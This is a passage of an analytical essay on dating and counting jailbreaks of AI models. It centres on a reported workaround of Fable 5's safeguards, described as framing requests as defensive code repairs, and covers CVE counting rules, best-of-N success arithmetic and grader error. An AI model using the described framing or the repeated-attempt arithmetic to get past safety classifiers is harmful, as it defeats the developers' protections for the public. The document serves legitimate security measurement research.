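Anthropic then gave the same material to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the single demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-level models. The tests support only the narrower conclusion that nothing in Amazon's report required such a model. The flaws in the report were already known or deliberately planted, and Anthropic called the ones it had seen simple and minor.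 The tests therefore don't show how Fable 5 would have done on harder code with the same technique.

### The stages and their dates

The table uses the stages of Arbaugh and colleagues and adds exploitation, which they tracked through reports of intrusions.

| Stage | Date | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 9 June for the gap in Fable 5's safeguards; unknown but earlier for the underlying ability | Anthropic |
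| Discovery | Between 9 and 11 June | Press reports; Amazon does not discuss details |
| Disclosure | To Anthropic, apparently by 11 June; to the government on 11 June | Unnamed sources in the press |
| Publicity | 12 June in outline, 15 June in detail | Anthropic, then Moussouris |
| Scripting | No separate date | None |
| Exploitation | No confirmed case | Unnamed officials' suspicion, which Anthropic disputes |
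| Correction | 1 July, with over 99% of cases blocked | Anthropic |
| Death | No date | None |

The flaw's birth date depends on what the flaw was. If it was a model's ability to find these vulnerabilities, it is older than Fable 5, because older models have the same ability. But other models gave this help without a jailbreak, whereas Anthropic had decided that Fable 5 should block such requests. If the flaw was the failure to block all of them, it began on 9 June, when the safeguards went into use. On this second view, Anthropic created the flaw by making its rules stricter and could have removed it by relaxing them. If Fable 5 had been allowed to review code for security problems, Amazon's researchers would have had no refusal to get around. By contrast, the flaw in the phf web directory would have let intruders in whatever its developers' policy was.

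The discovery can be dated to within about two days, which is very precise compared with most software flaws, but it is only the first reported discovery. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) goes further and credits Amazon and five other companies with finding the workaround. The companies may have found it independently or heard about it from one another.

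It is not certain which jailbreak these dates should describe. The evidence is much stronger for Amazon's report as the trigger for the shutdown, since Anthropic and several news organizations with sources in the administration all point to it. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, instead attributes the shutdown to a public jailbreak by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, but gives no source. Hall was writing for 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells tools for testing models. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says that officials were reportedly alarmed by both Amazon's report and another researcher's. Anthropic also disputed the public jailbreak. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, it replied that the method did not get past the separate classifiers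 and that Fable 5 had not written some of the outputs.

This jailbreak had almost no separate scripting stage. With phf, intrusions rose only after a script appeared. But anyone can copy a change in how a request is phrased, so a clear description can largely replace a script, though the later steps in Amazon's test did take manual effort. By the time Moussouris published her description, Fable 5 had been offline for almost three days.

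The evidence of exploitation is weak. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the method. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) instead describes the report as saying that officials suspected such a group had gained access to Mythos, which would be a different event because it need not have involved getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Mowshowitz's *The Once and Future Fable 3* (2026) says The Verge later found that Semafor had confused the matter with a brief incident some weeks earlier.

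### A correction date without an end date

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company does not say how many attempts it made, how much it varied the wording or how often the old classifier had blocked the same technique. The figure therefore indicates roughly how often the technique still works, but not how much the update reduced its success rate. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

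The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. A user who tries the technique today may therefore get much the same help from the older model, which is unusual for a patch. This makes sense if its purpose is to keep Mythos-level abilities out of reach.

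One can still calculate a time to patch of 20 days, from 11 June, when Anthropic apparently knew of the problem, to 1 July. That is well under the 52-day average for flaws that Google's Project Zero reported in 2021. The comparison is somewhat generous to Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to hurry while its most capable models were offline. The return date also depended on the government as well as on the classifier.

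The window of exposure was shorter still. Fable 5 was available for a little over three days before Anthropic shut it down, which ended the exposure well before the fix was ready. No vendor could have shut down phf everywhere, because it was running on other people's servers. Hosting the model also removed the slow last stage of software patching, since users who returned on 1 July got the new classifier without installing anything. But the short window applies only to Fable 5, and anyone who wanted the same help with the same code could get it from another model throughout those three weeks.

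A flaw reaches death when too few systems remain open to it to matter. That point is hard to date for a single hosted model that still lets the technique through in up to 1% of cases, and whose classifiers keep changing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that a looser biology classifier had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session on cybersecurity. The 99% figure predates these changes. A looser cybersecurity classifier might let the technique through more often, but it would take a new test to find out.

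### Was it a jailbreak?

The Commerce Department's public case concerned who might obtain the models. In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get them, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, says he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later defended the decision before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). The government could hold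 this position even if Amazon's finding were minor.

Others in or near the administration made stronger claims. Presidential adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had bypassed the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks thought such a bypass was almost certain to be serious. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. A White House official said that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

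Amazon has said very little in public. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks and that the company does not share the details. In that statement, the spokesperson did not call the finding a jailbreak or say how serious it was.

Anthropic calls the finding a borderline case. Its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic counts getting an answer to a request within the margin as a minor jailbreak, and says that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this kind. But its explanation gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, and ambiguous requests are a separate blocked category beyond the margin. The researchers may therefore have got slightly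 further than "borderline" suggests.

Moussouris denies that there was a bypass. She thinks the requests worked because they were defensive, since defenders need a model that can repair code, explain why the repair matters and write tests for it. She wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defense. Anthropic's classifier has since shown that a developer can block the technique most of the time, but the extra false alarms are the kind of drawback she predicted. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The signatories add little independent evidence about the report, since Luta Security notes that her colleagues had not read it.

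Much of the disagreement is about what Anthropic had forbidden. A request for repairs would not have broken a rule against asking the model to look for vulnerabilities, but the repairs would have broken a rule against revealing where the vulnerabilities were, because they showed the locations. The new classifier resolved the question for later users by blocking the behavior, but that does not establish what the rule was on 9 June.

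It is easier to test how dangerous the technique was. Mowshowitz, who thinks there was no jailbreak, considers the objection that a safeguard failure is a problem even if it has done little harm. He proposes a test on real, unpatched code with an exploitable flaw that Mythos had found but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One group would attack the code using Fable 5 and the disputed technique, without knowing where the flaw was, and another would use the two weaker models. If the first group did better, the technique would have given attackers a new capability. If it did no better, Fable 5 might still have answered a request that Anthropic meant it to refuse.

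## What counts as one jailbreak

To calculate an average over many jailbreaks, researchers need a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same one. The rule determines how many cases go into the average and when each one begins. An account of Fable 5's suspension doesn't need this rule, because it can leave open how many jailbreaks there were.

### How the CVE Program counts software flaws

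Software has such a rule. Vendors, national response teams, bug bounty companies and other organizations assign CVE identifiers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the current edition of which took effect on 25 August. Under the main test, flaws should get separate identifiers if they are independently fixable, meaning that someone could repair one and leave the other in place. If one error can occur only as a result of another, the two count as a single flaw.

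Suppose a browser is missing a safety check in the code that opens images and another in the code that opens fonts. A programmer can add either check without the other, so these count as two flaws. Attackers could build thousands of different malicious images that exploit the first flaw, but the count would still be two, because adding the image check would stop them all.

Under the same rules, a flaw in code that several products share gets one identifier. If developers made the same mistake independently, each affected product gets its own. When a specification that many products follow, such as a communications protocol, can be implemented securely, each product that implements it insecurely gets its own identifier. Otherwise, one identifier covers them all.

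### Why the test does not settle the matter for jailbreaks

For a jailbreak, the result of this test depends on what counts as a fix. A developer can nearly always block one exact prompt without affecting any others. If that counts as a fix, nearly every prompt is independently fixable and should have its own number.

Spring and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a filter is only a mitigation. Nobody could then fix one jailbreak separately from the rest, because nobody knows how to fix any of them. The CVE Program assigns one identifier by default when it is unclear whether two issues can be fixed independently. Applied to jailbreaks, this rule could put everything that works on a model into one entry that opens on release day and stays open. That count would be valid but useless for calculating how long jailbreaks last.

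The same rules could give a count of zero, because the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" should not be treated as a vulnerability unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The rule does not mention jailbreaks, but safety classifiers seem to fit the description, since Anthropic says full robustness is probably impossible.

A developer that wanted CVE numbers for its jailbreaks would still have a good case. Numbering authorities should generally accept a supplier's statement that its own product has a vulnerability, and they must not refuse a number just because the product uses AI. If the decision is unclear, they should lean towards assigning one. But the developer would have to decide for itself what each number referred to.

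### Five possible units

The smallest unit is a single prompt. Prompts are easy to tell apart, but anyone can make a new one by changing a few words. A larger unit is a family of variants, which is a group of prompts with similar wording. Researchers have used software to group the "Do Anything Now" prompts that ChatGPT users shared online, but the number of families depends on how similar two prompts must be to belong to the same family.

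A technique is a broader unit, and counting techniques takes more judgment. Asking for forbidden information in a story and asking for it in a play could count as one technique or two. Counting a technique once for each model version it works on is the closest match to a CVE entry, which usually describes a flaw in particular versions of a product. The broadest unit is an underlying weakness that many models share, such as refusal training that covers too few ways of asking.

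Suppose two companies offer cooking assistants that refuse to give dessert recipes. One company has two versions in use and the other has one. In one month, 40 people working separately each report a different prompt that got a recipe from one of the three models. A reviewer sorts the prompts into 12 families of close rewordings and then into three techniques: asking in a story, asking in another language and spreading the request over several messages. The story technique works on all three models, and the other two each work on two. The reviewer suspects that all 40 prompts worked for the same reason, which is that both companies trained their models to refuse mainly short, direct requests in English.

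| Unit | Count for the month | When an entry would close |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 40 | That wording stops working |
| Family of variants | 12 | No prompt in the family works |
| Technique on one model version | 7 | The technique stops working on that version, or the company retires it |
| Technique | 3 | The technique stops working on every model |
| Shared weakness | 1 | The models refuse dessert requests however people phrase them |

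The counts would also change for different reasons. If a larger reward brought in 80 prompts the next month, all using the same three techniques, the prompt count would double and the technique count would stay at three. If the first company released another version and all three techniques worked on it, the count of techniques on model versions would rise from seven to ten, although nobody had discovered anything new.

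Existing records lack the information needed for some of these counts. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that a name such as Claude covers several model families and versions, with different modes and ways to access them. To repair a flaw, a developer needs to know the model, the version and whether the person who found it used a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the reporting forms in the survey ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. Someone whose technique works on several companies' models has to report it to each company, so one discovery can appear in several totals.

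### An identifier for the algorithm or for the model

In a thought experiment, Spring and colleagues compare a very broad unit with a much narrower one. Their examples are image classifiers and object detectors, but the choice between the two units is similar for chatbots.

The researchers first considered giving the identifier to the learning algorithm. The CERT center had warned in a note that attackers could make classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors, mislabel whatever they liked. The researchers went through the CVE rules of the time and concluded that the problem should get a single identifier covering every system trained this way. The rules called for one identifier when a product had no secure way to use something it relied on, and nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent. The 2026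 edition of the rules keeps that provision.

Some of the CERT center's own analysts disliked this result. No company or standards body owns gradient descent, so it was unclear who would be responsible for fixing the problem. Many organizations also require their staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE number, which would be impossible here. Several analysts wanted to record the problem as a type of weakness instead, in the Common Weakness Enumeration. That list describes general kinds of mistake, while the CVE list covers flaws in particular products.

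The researchers then considered giving the identifier to a trained model. Their example was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid the wearer from two widely available models that detect people in images. An entry for a model can include practical advice, such as enforcing a dress code or switching to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt. The disadvantage is the number of entries, because one algorithm can produce many models, and programmers had released versions of both detectors in several software frameworks. Some versions might be similar enough to share a number, but somebody would have to keep track of them all. Spring and colleagues expected no more than several hundred such entries a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE numbers assigned in 2019.

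They also suggested that some versions of a model might be too short-lived to justify an identifier. This is a bigger problem for jailbreaks, because the safeguards around a chatbot can change while the main model stays the same. If a developer updated its safeguards daily, as in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues, and each update counted as a new version, one technique could lead to a new entry every day.

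The two choices would produce very different lifetimes. An entry for the algorithm would stay open until researchers found a secure way to train models. An entry for a model would close when the developer retired that model, even if its replacement had the same weakness. Average lifetimes for model entries would depend partly on how often developers replace their models.

### How many old jailbreaks worked on each new Claude model

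0DIN published counts of working jailbreaks four days after Anthropic took Fable 5 offline. The company keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and tries them on new models. Hall reports that 130 entries worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. He calls the last figure a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short. The article also promotes the scanner that 0DIN sells, so the company benefits if readers conclude that even the best-protected models need regular checks.

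Hall credits Anthropic with steady improvement, and the figures do point that way. But he leaves out four things that readers would need in order to interpret them:

- The size of the catalogue. Eleven successes would be about 7% of 150 entries but only 0.2% of 5,000.
- The threshold for success. A vague answer to a forbidden question may or may not have counted.
- The number of attempts. An entry that fails on the first try might work on a later one.
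- The rule for duplicates. The catalogue might list techniques, or it might list many variants of each.

If 0DIN used the same catalogue and method each time, the catalogue's size would not matter much for the trend. The number of working entries fell by 30% from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and by 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. If the catalogue grew between tests, the success rate fell faster than the number of working entries. But the Fable 5 test might have covered fewer entries before the suspension ended access, which would explain part of the second drop.

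The missing rule for duplicates is harder to work around. Thirty-nine fewer entries worked on Opus 4.8 than on its predecessor. That could mean 39 separate techniques stopped working, or that one change blocked a single technique with 39 variants. Anthropic would have made much broader progress in the first case.

The counts also cover only jailbreaks that people had found before each model came out. Developers may have trained their newer models to resist some of these, so readers cannot tell from a low count how many new ones remain to be found. The 11 entries that worked on Fable 5 were all older than its release on 9 June 2026. Their lifetimes began on that date if the unit is the technique on one model version, but earlier, on dates that Hall does not give, if the unit is the technique alone.

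### When two people find the same flaw

Researchers call it rediscovery when two parties independently find the same flaw. The rate of rediscovery matters to a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret, because someone else may find it and use it against the public. It also helps companies judge how urgently to fix a privately reported flaw. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for three years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other.

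In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerability records, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that at least two different parties had reported the same flaw in 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, while only two of 57 OpenSSL flaws had a second finder. For Android and Chrome, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The researchers could observe rediscovery only until a flaw became public, because few people have reason to report it after that.

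The RAND study of secret exploits found a lower rate. According to Ablon, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of zero-days after one year. The Intercept (2017) reported a figure of 40% over the full 14 years of data. RAND compared one private group's holdings with what later became public, whereas Herr and colleagues compared reports to the same vendor. Jason Healey of Columbia University told The Intercept that RAND's method misses the overlaps that worry critics most, in which another government or a criminal group finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. The true rate could therefore be higher than 5.7%.

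Both studies needed a rule for when to count two flaws as one. Herr and colleagues counted closely related flaws as the same if they were functionally identical. They also manually checked the reports marked as duplicates in Chrome's records. In one case, two people had submitted apparent duplicates of an earlier report. The researchers counted neither, because one involved unrelated software and nobody could reproduce the other.

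The manual check began because the original paper had mistakenly relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, as Herr and Schneier explained in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017). Many of those duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system, and others were repeat reports from one person. After a first correction, Herr and Schneier put Chrome's rate at 6% to 9%, depending on the period. The full revision later raised it to 10.8%.

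The choice of unit could change a rediscovery rate much more for jailbreaks. In the dessert example, 40 people worked separately and no two sent the same prompt, so the rate for prompts is 0%. If six of the 12 families had more than one finder, the rate for families is 50%. If several people used each technique, the rate for techniques is 100%. A government or company keeping a jailbreak secret could get any of these rates from the same reports when estimating whether others would find it.

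It can also be hard to tell whether two people found a jailbreak independently. Longpre and colleagues note that people post many jailbreaks on social media, so the second person to report one may have copied the first. Reproducing a report is also less reliable than for software vulnerabilities, because a reviewer who tries a jailbreak that works only some of the time may see it fail and wrongly discard a real rediscovery.

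### Software counts are partly conventional too

A defender of jailbreak counts could reply that software vulnerabilities have never had a natural unit of counting either, and the history of CVE numbers supports this. According to HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, the CVE program used to group flaws by type. If one researcher published five flaws of the same type in the same version of a product within a day, the flaws shared one CVE number, whereas under the present rules they could get five.

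HSSEDI proposed the change because security experts had not agreed on how to define types of flaw, and identifying each flaw's type took a lot of research. It expected the simpler rule to cut the time needed to assign a number by about 10%, so convenience influenced what counts as one vulnerability. The CVE Program now forbids applying rule changes to existing identifiers, so a long series of annual totals can mix entries counted under different rules. Numbering authorities also have discretion over what "independently fixable" means, and they can merge or split entries later. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules*, commenting on an earlier edition of the rules, found that much ambiguity remained about flaws in protocols, frameworks and other components that products depend on.

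A count can be useful even when convention decides what counts as one item. The scoring system EPSS makes good predictions about CVE entries, although conventions determine what gets its own entry. If a jailbreak tester published its counting rule and followed it consistently, the trend in its counts could be informative even if the totals were somewhat arbitrary.

However, disagreements about software are usually easier to settle, because an engineer can repair one flaw and check whether the attack on the other still works. With the source code and a few hours, two analysts would probably agree in most cases, but analysts often lacked the information or time for this. HSSEDI describes a rule of thumb that gave the CVE team five minutes to look for each missing detail.

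One could apply the same test to two jailbreaks by blocking one and checking whether the other still worked, but the result would depend on how broad a block the developer had chosen. A filter for one exact prompt would leave the other working, while a broad classifier might stop both, along with some harmless requests. Programmers can also make broad changes, such as rewriting a whole component and removing ten flaws at once. But a much smaller repair, such as adding the browser's missing image check, can stop every malicious file that exploits one flaw. The smallest repair for a jailbreak blocks only one prompt, and a reworded version may still work.

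A fair comparison would have several reviewers count the flaws in the same set of real software reports and the jailbreaks in the same set of real jailbreak reports, then measure how closely their totals agreed in each case. An invented example can show how the choice of unit changes a lifecycle statistic, though not how much reviewers would disagree. Suppose 30 of the 40 dessert prompts used the story technique and all stopped working after five days, while the other ten, five from each of the two remaining techniques, lasted 95 days. The average lifetime is 27.5 days per prompt and 65 days per technique. Both figures are correct, so a company could publish the first to appear faster at stopping jailbreaks.

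## Attacks that succeed only some of the time

Once researchers agree on what counts as one jailbreak, they must establish whether it works on a given model. A jailbreak sent to the same model twice in the same words may get a full answer the first time and a refusal the second. Testers can estimate its probability of success, but a lifecycle date requires a moment when something starts or stops being true.

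### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software running the model draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. If the model is fairly likely to begin either a refusal or a harmful answer, chance decides which one the user gets. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. However, *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that some models' answers varied even then.

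Small changes of wording can also turn a refusal into an answer, and some automated attacks change the text slightly on every attempt. The developer of a hosted chatbot can also update a classifier without telling users. An update changes the probability of success, whereas sampling only affects how one attempt turns out, but an outsider may not be able to tell an update from a run of bad luck.

Finally, the grader may make mistakes or reach different verdicts on the same answer. A recorded success therefore depends on the wording, the model's answer and the grader's verdict, all of which can vary between attempts.

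### The chance of success after many attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Anthropic reported a block rate of over 99% for Fable 5, which would allow a *p* of at most about 1%. At a *p* of 1%, an attacker has about even odds of at least one success after 69 attempts and a 99% chance after 459. The number of attempts, *k*, needed for any other chance *c* of at least one success is ln(1 − *c*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

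Real attackers may do better than this because they can learn from their failures, or worse because the developer bans their accounts. The formula also applies to a single request, but testers usually report an average over many, and putting that average into the formula can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose *p* is 2% for half the requests on a list and zero for the other half. The average is 1%, but with repeated attempts the results soon differ from those for a list where *p* is 1% for every request.

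| Attempts per request | Requests unblocked if *p* is 1% for all | Requests unblocked if *p* is 2% for half and zero for half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 69 | 50% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 459 | 99% | 50% |

A tester who tries each request once cannot tell the two lists apart. After 459 attempts at each request, one model has complied with nearly all of them, while more attempts on the other would produce no further successes.

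Measurements on real models show that requests differ a great deal in how many attempts it takes to unblock them. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made up to 1,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. They ran three automated attacks on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the answers with two graders. One attack, which made small random changes to the text, unblocked 83.3% of the requests on GPT-4.1-mini within 200 attempts and 92.6% within 1,000, according to one grader.

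The success rate rose much more slowly than it would have if all the requests had been equally hard. After 200 attempts, the attack had failed on 16.7% of them. With equal difficulty, 1,000 attempts would have left 0.167^5, or about 0.01%, but the measured figure was 7.4%. The attack succeeds on the easy requests early, and the hard ones that remain take many more attempts. Feng and colleagues describe this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities that vary from case to case. With this distribution, the share of requests still blocked after a large number of attempts *N* falls roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α depends on the attack, the model and the grader. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the attempts halves that share.

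The order of a list of the most serious jailbreaks could also depend on how many attempts each attack is allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random text changes did worse on the first attempt than an attack that used a specially trained model to write additions to the request, but they had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

### What a run of failures can prove

A jailbreak that fails in every test may still work occasionally. If *p* were 3%, a hundred independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. More generally, if all *n* attempts fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, since −ln 0.05 is about 3. To show that *p* is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000.

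The bound never reaches zero, and the remaining risk can matter. A hundred failures are compatible with a *p* of just under 3%, and at that rate another hundred attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester who tries 100 different requests once each has bounded only their average success rate, and one of those requests might still succeed half the time.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older and fairly small model, without any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none of their three automated graders marked any of the 50 as a success. When they sent each request 100 times, even the grader with the lowest count found at least one success for half of the requests. These results are compatible because zero successes in 50 tries is consistent with an average *p* of up to 6%.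 If *p* had been 3% for half the requests and zero for the rest, the average would have been only 1.5%, but nearly all of the first half would have succeeded at least once in 100 attempts.

Treating a run of failures as proof of safety makes forecasts of attack success too low. Feng and colleagues tested a simple method that made 100 attempts at each request, took the observed success rate as *p* and used the formula to predict the result of 1,000 attempts. A request with no successes in the first 100 attempts gets a *p* of zero, so the method predicts that it will never succeed. The method's forecasts were too low in 11 of 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, and were off by 12 percentage points on average. A forecast that allowed for the spread in *p* was off by 1.7 points.

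### When the grader is wrong

All these calculations assume that a recorded success is a real one. Nguyen and colleagues compared their three graders on eight attacks against Llama 2 and two other small models. The simplest grader counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Another is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and the third is a language model that judges how specific and convincing an answer is. For an attack that translates requests into less common languages, the phrase list gave a success rate of 96.0%, the classifier 62.7% and the language model 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 selected answers from one of the target models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

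Repeated attempts make false positives more serious, because each one gives the grader another chance to err. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as successes. If its errors are independent, after 50 tries per request it will have counted the attack as successful on about 39.5% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. With 1,000 tries per request and an error rate of only 0.1%, the figure would be about 63%.

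Some of the measured growth in success may therefore come from the graders. Feng and colleagues treat the grader's verdict as part of each attempt, and the success rate after 1,000 attempts was up to ten percentage points lower with one grader than with the other. In the test on Llama 2, the share of requests counted as unblocked after 100 tries was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on which of the three graders was used. One of the researchers read through the answers and informally judged the share to be about 42%, which suggests that repeated asking did work on many of the requests.

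A grader can also give different verdicts on the same output. Monteuuis and colleagues had two automated graders judge the results of four attacks on five models, with up to ten gradings for each jailbreak prompt. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten, instead of one out of one, lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in every setup. The drop disappeared when they set the grader's temperature to zero, so the grader's randomness had caused it. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test set had only ten prompts, so one changed result moves the rate by ten points.

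The choice of grader seems to matter less for comparing models than for comparing attacks. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) scored 79 models with both a phrase list and a language model and found a correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of success rates. Nguyen and colleagues found that the same model was the weakest under all three graders, even though the ranking of attacks changed.

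### Unsafe answers with and without a jailbreak

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often models give unsafe answers without a jailbreak and how much jailbreaks change that rate. MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems. The paper reports results for eight models whose weights are publicly available. The researchers adapted twelve known attacks but dropped one from the results because the grader could not handle it properly.

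The researchers used 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. They sent each model every request in plain form, and also sent versions transformed by the attacks. For most categories, an answer counted as unsafe if it treated the harmful behavior as acceptable or gave specific, usable help with it. The attacks could not adapt to a model's answers or continue the conversation.

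The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. The rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. Attacks based on role-play and templates had the highest average rate, at 35.7%, while several other kinds had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the rate for plain requests. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The results do not show whether these models recognized the attacks, failed to understand the altered requests, or gave answers that the grader misread.

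Dating a jailbreak is harder when the model sometimes gives unsafe answers to plain requests. An unsafe answer to a jailbreak prompt does not show that the jailbreak caused it, because the model might have answered the plain request similarly. A jailbreak changes how often the model gives unsafe answers, sometimes making them less frequent, rather than switching the model from safe to unsafe.

However, the 11.08% baseline partly reflects how the researchers chose the requests. They kept only those that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely in an earlier screening, so the figure does not estimate how often models answer harmful requests in general. But the argument requires only that such requests exist.

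The benchmark's grader also made many mistakes. Compared with human labels, it marked 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. The second figure cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because a grader that flagged 37.9% of safe answers and most unsafe ones would have produced a measured rate of at least 37.9%, and the measured rate was 18.65%. The error rates on the benchmark's own answers must therefore have been different, by an unknown amount. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They also caution against treating the drop from an earlier version's 19.8-point gap as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and grader had all changed.

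### Software exploits fail too

A defender of the software comparison could reply that exploits are also unreliable, and that people assign dates to vulnerabilities anyway. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) provides good recent evidence of this. It studied flaws in the Linux kernel, the operating-system core that Android is built on. Linux fixes often take months to reach Android phones, so the researchers tested whether an AI model could use a published fix to attack phones that did not have it yet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol built 17 working exploits that let an ordinary app take full control of the device.

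They then ran each exploit ten times, starting from a freshly booted virtual phone every time.

| Successful runs out of ten | Number of exploits |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |

Ten runs are too few to measure reliability precisely. Even for an exploit that succeeded in all ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 72% to 100%. The table also shows results after the AI model reworked the five least reliable exploits. One improved from four successes in ten runs to ten, at a computing cost of $7.76, while another stayed at three after more than $300 of work.

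The failures came mainly from timing and from the layout of the phone's memory. Some exploits must act within a tiny interval, in one case less than a millionth of a second, while other processes are running. By the same formula for repeated attempts, an exploit that works one time in ten has slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in seven tries, provided that a failed try does no lasting damage. But a failed exploit can crash the phone, whereas an attacker can usually ask again after an AI model refuses a request.

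Jailbreaks and software exploits can both fail some of the time, but they differ in what researchers can establish without running the attack. Shehada and Qian dated each flaw from the history of the code. On a given branch of Android's kernel, the vulnerable period began with the change that introduced the flaw and ended just before the change that fixed it. They could not identify both changes in every case. Where they could, the randomness of an exploit's success did not affect the dates, because the code alone determined whether the flaw was present.

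That fact does not show whether anyone can exploit the flaw. Of 152 flaws that seemed to affect Android, the AI model triggered only 38 from an ordinary app. Android's permission rules often blocked the others. The model also failed to produce a verified exploit for three flaws that other people had already exploited in public. Even when the model failed, people could still see the flaw by reading the faulty code.

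### Is there a comparable fact about a model?

The best candidate is the probability of success, *p*. Helm and colleagues describe a model as a random mapping, in which each query has its own fixed distribution of possible answers. *p* has a definite value, whether or not anyone has measured it, and it changes only if the model, the settings, the exact prompt or the standard for success changes. It is as much a fact about the system as a missing check is about a program.

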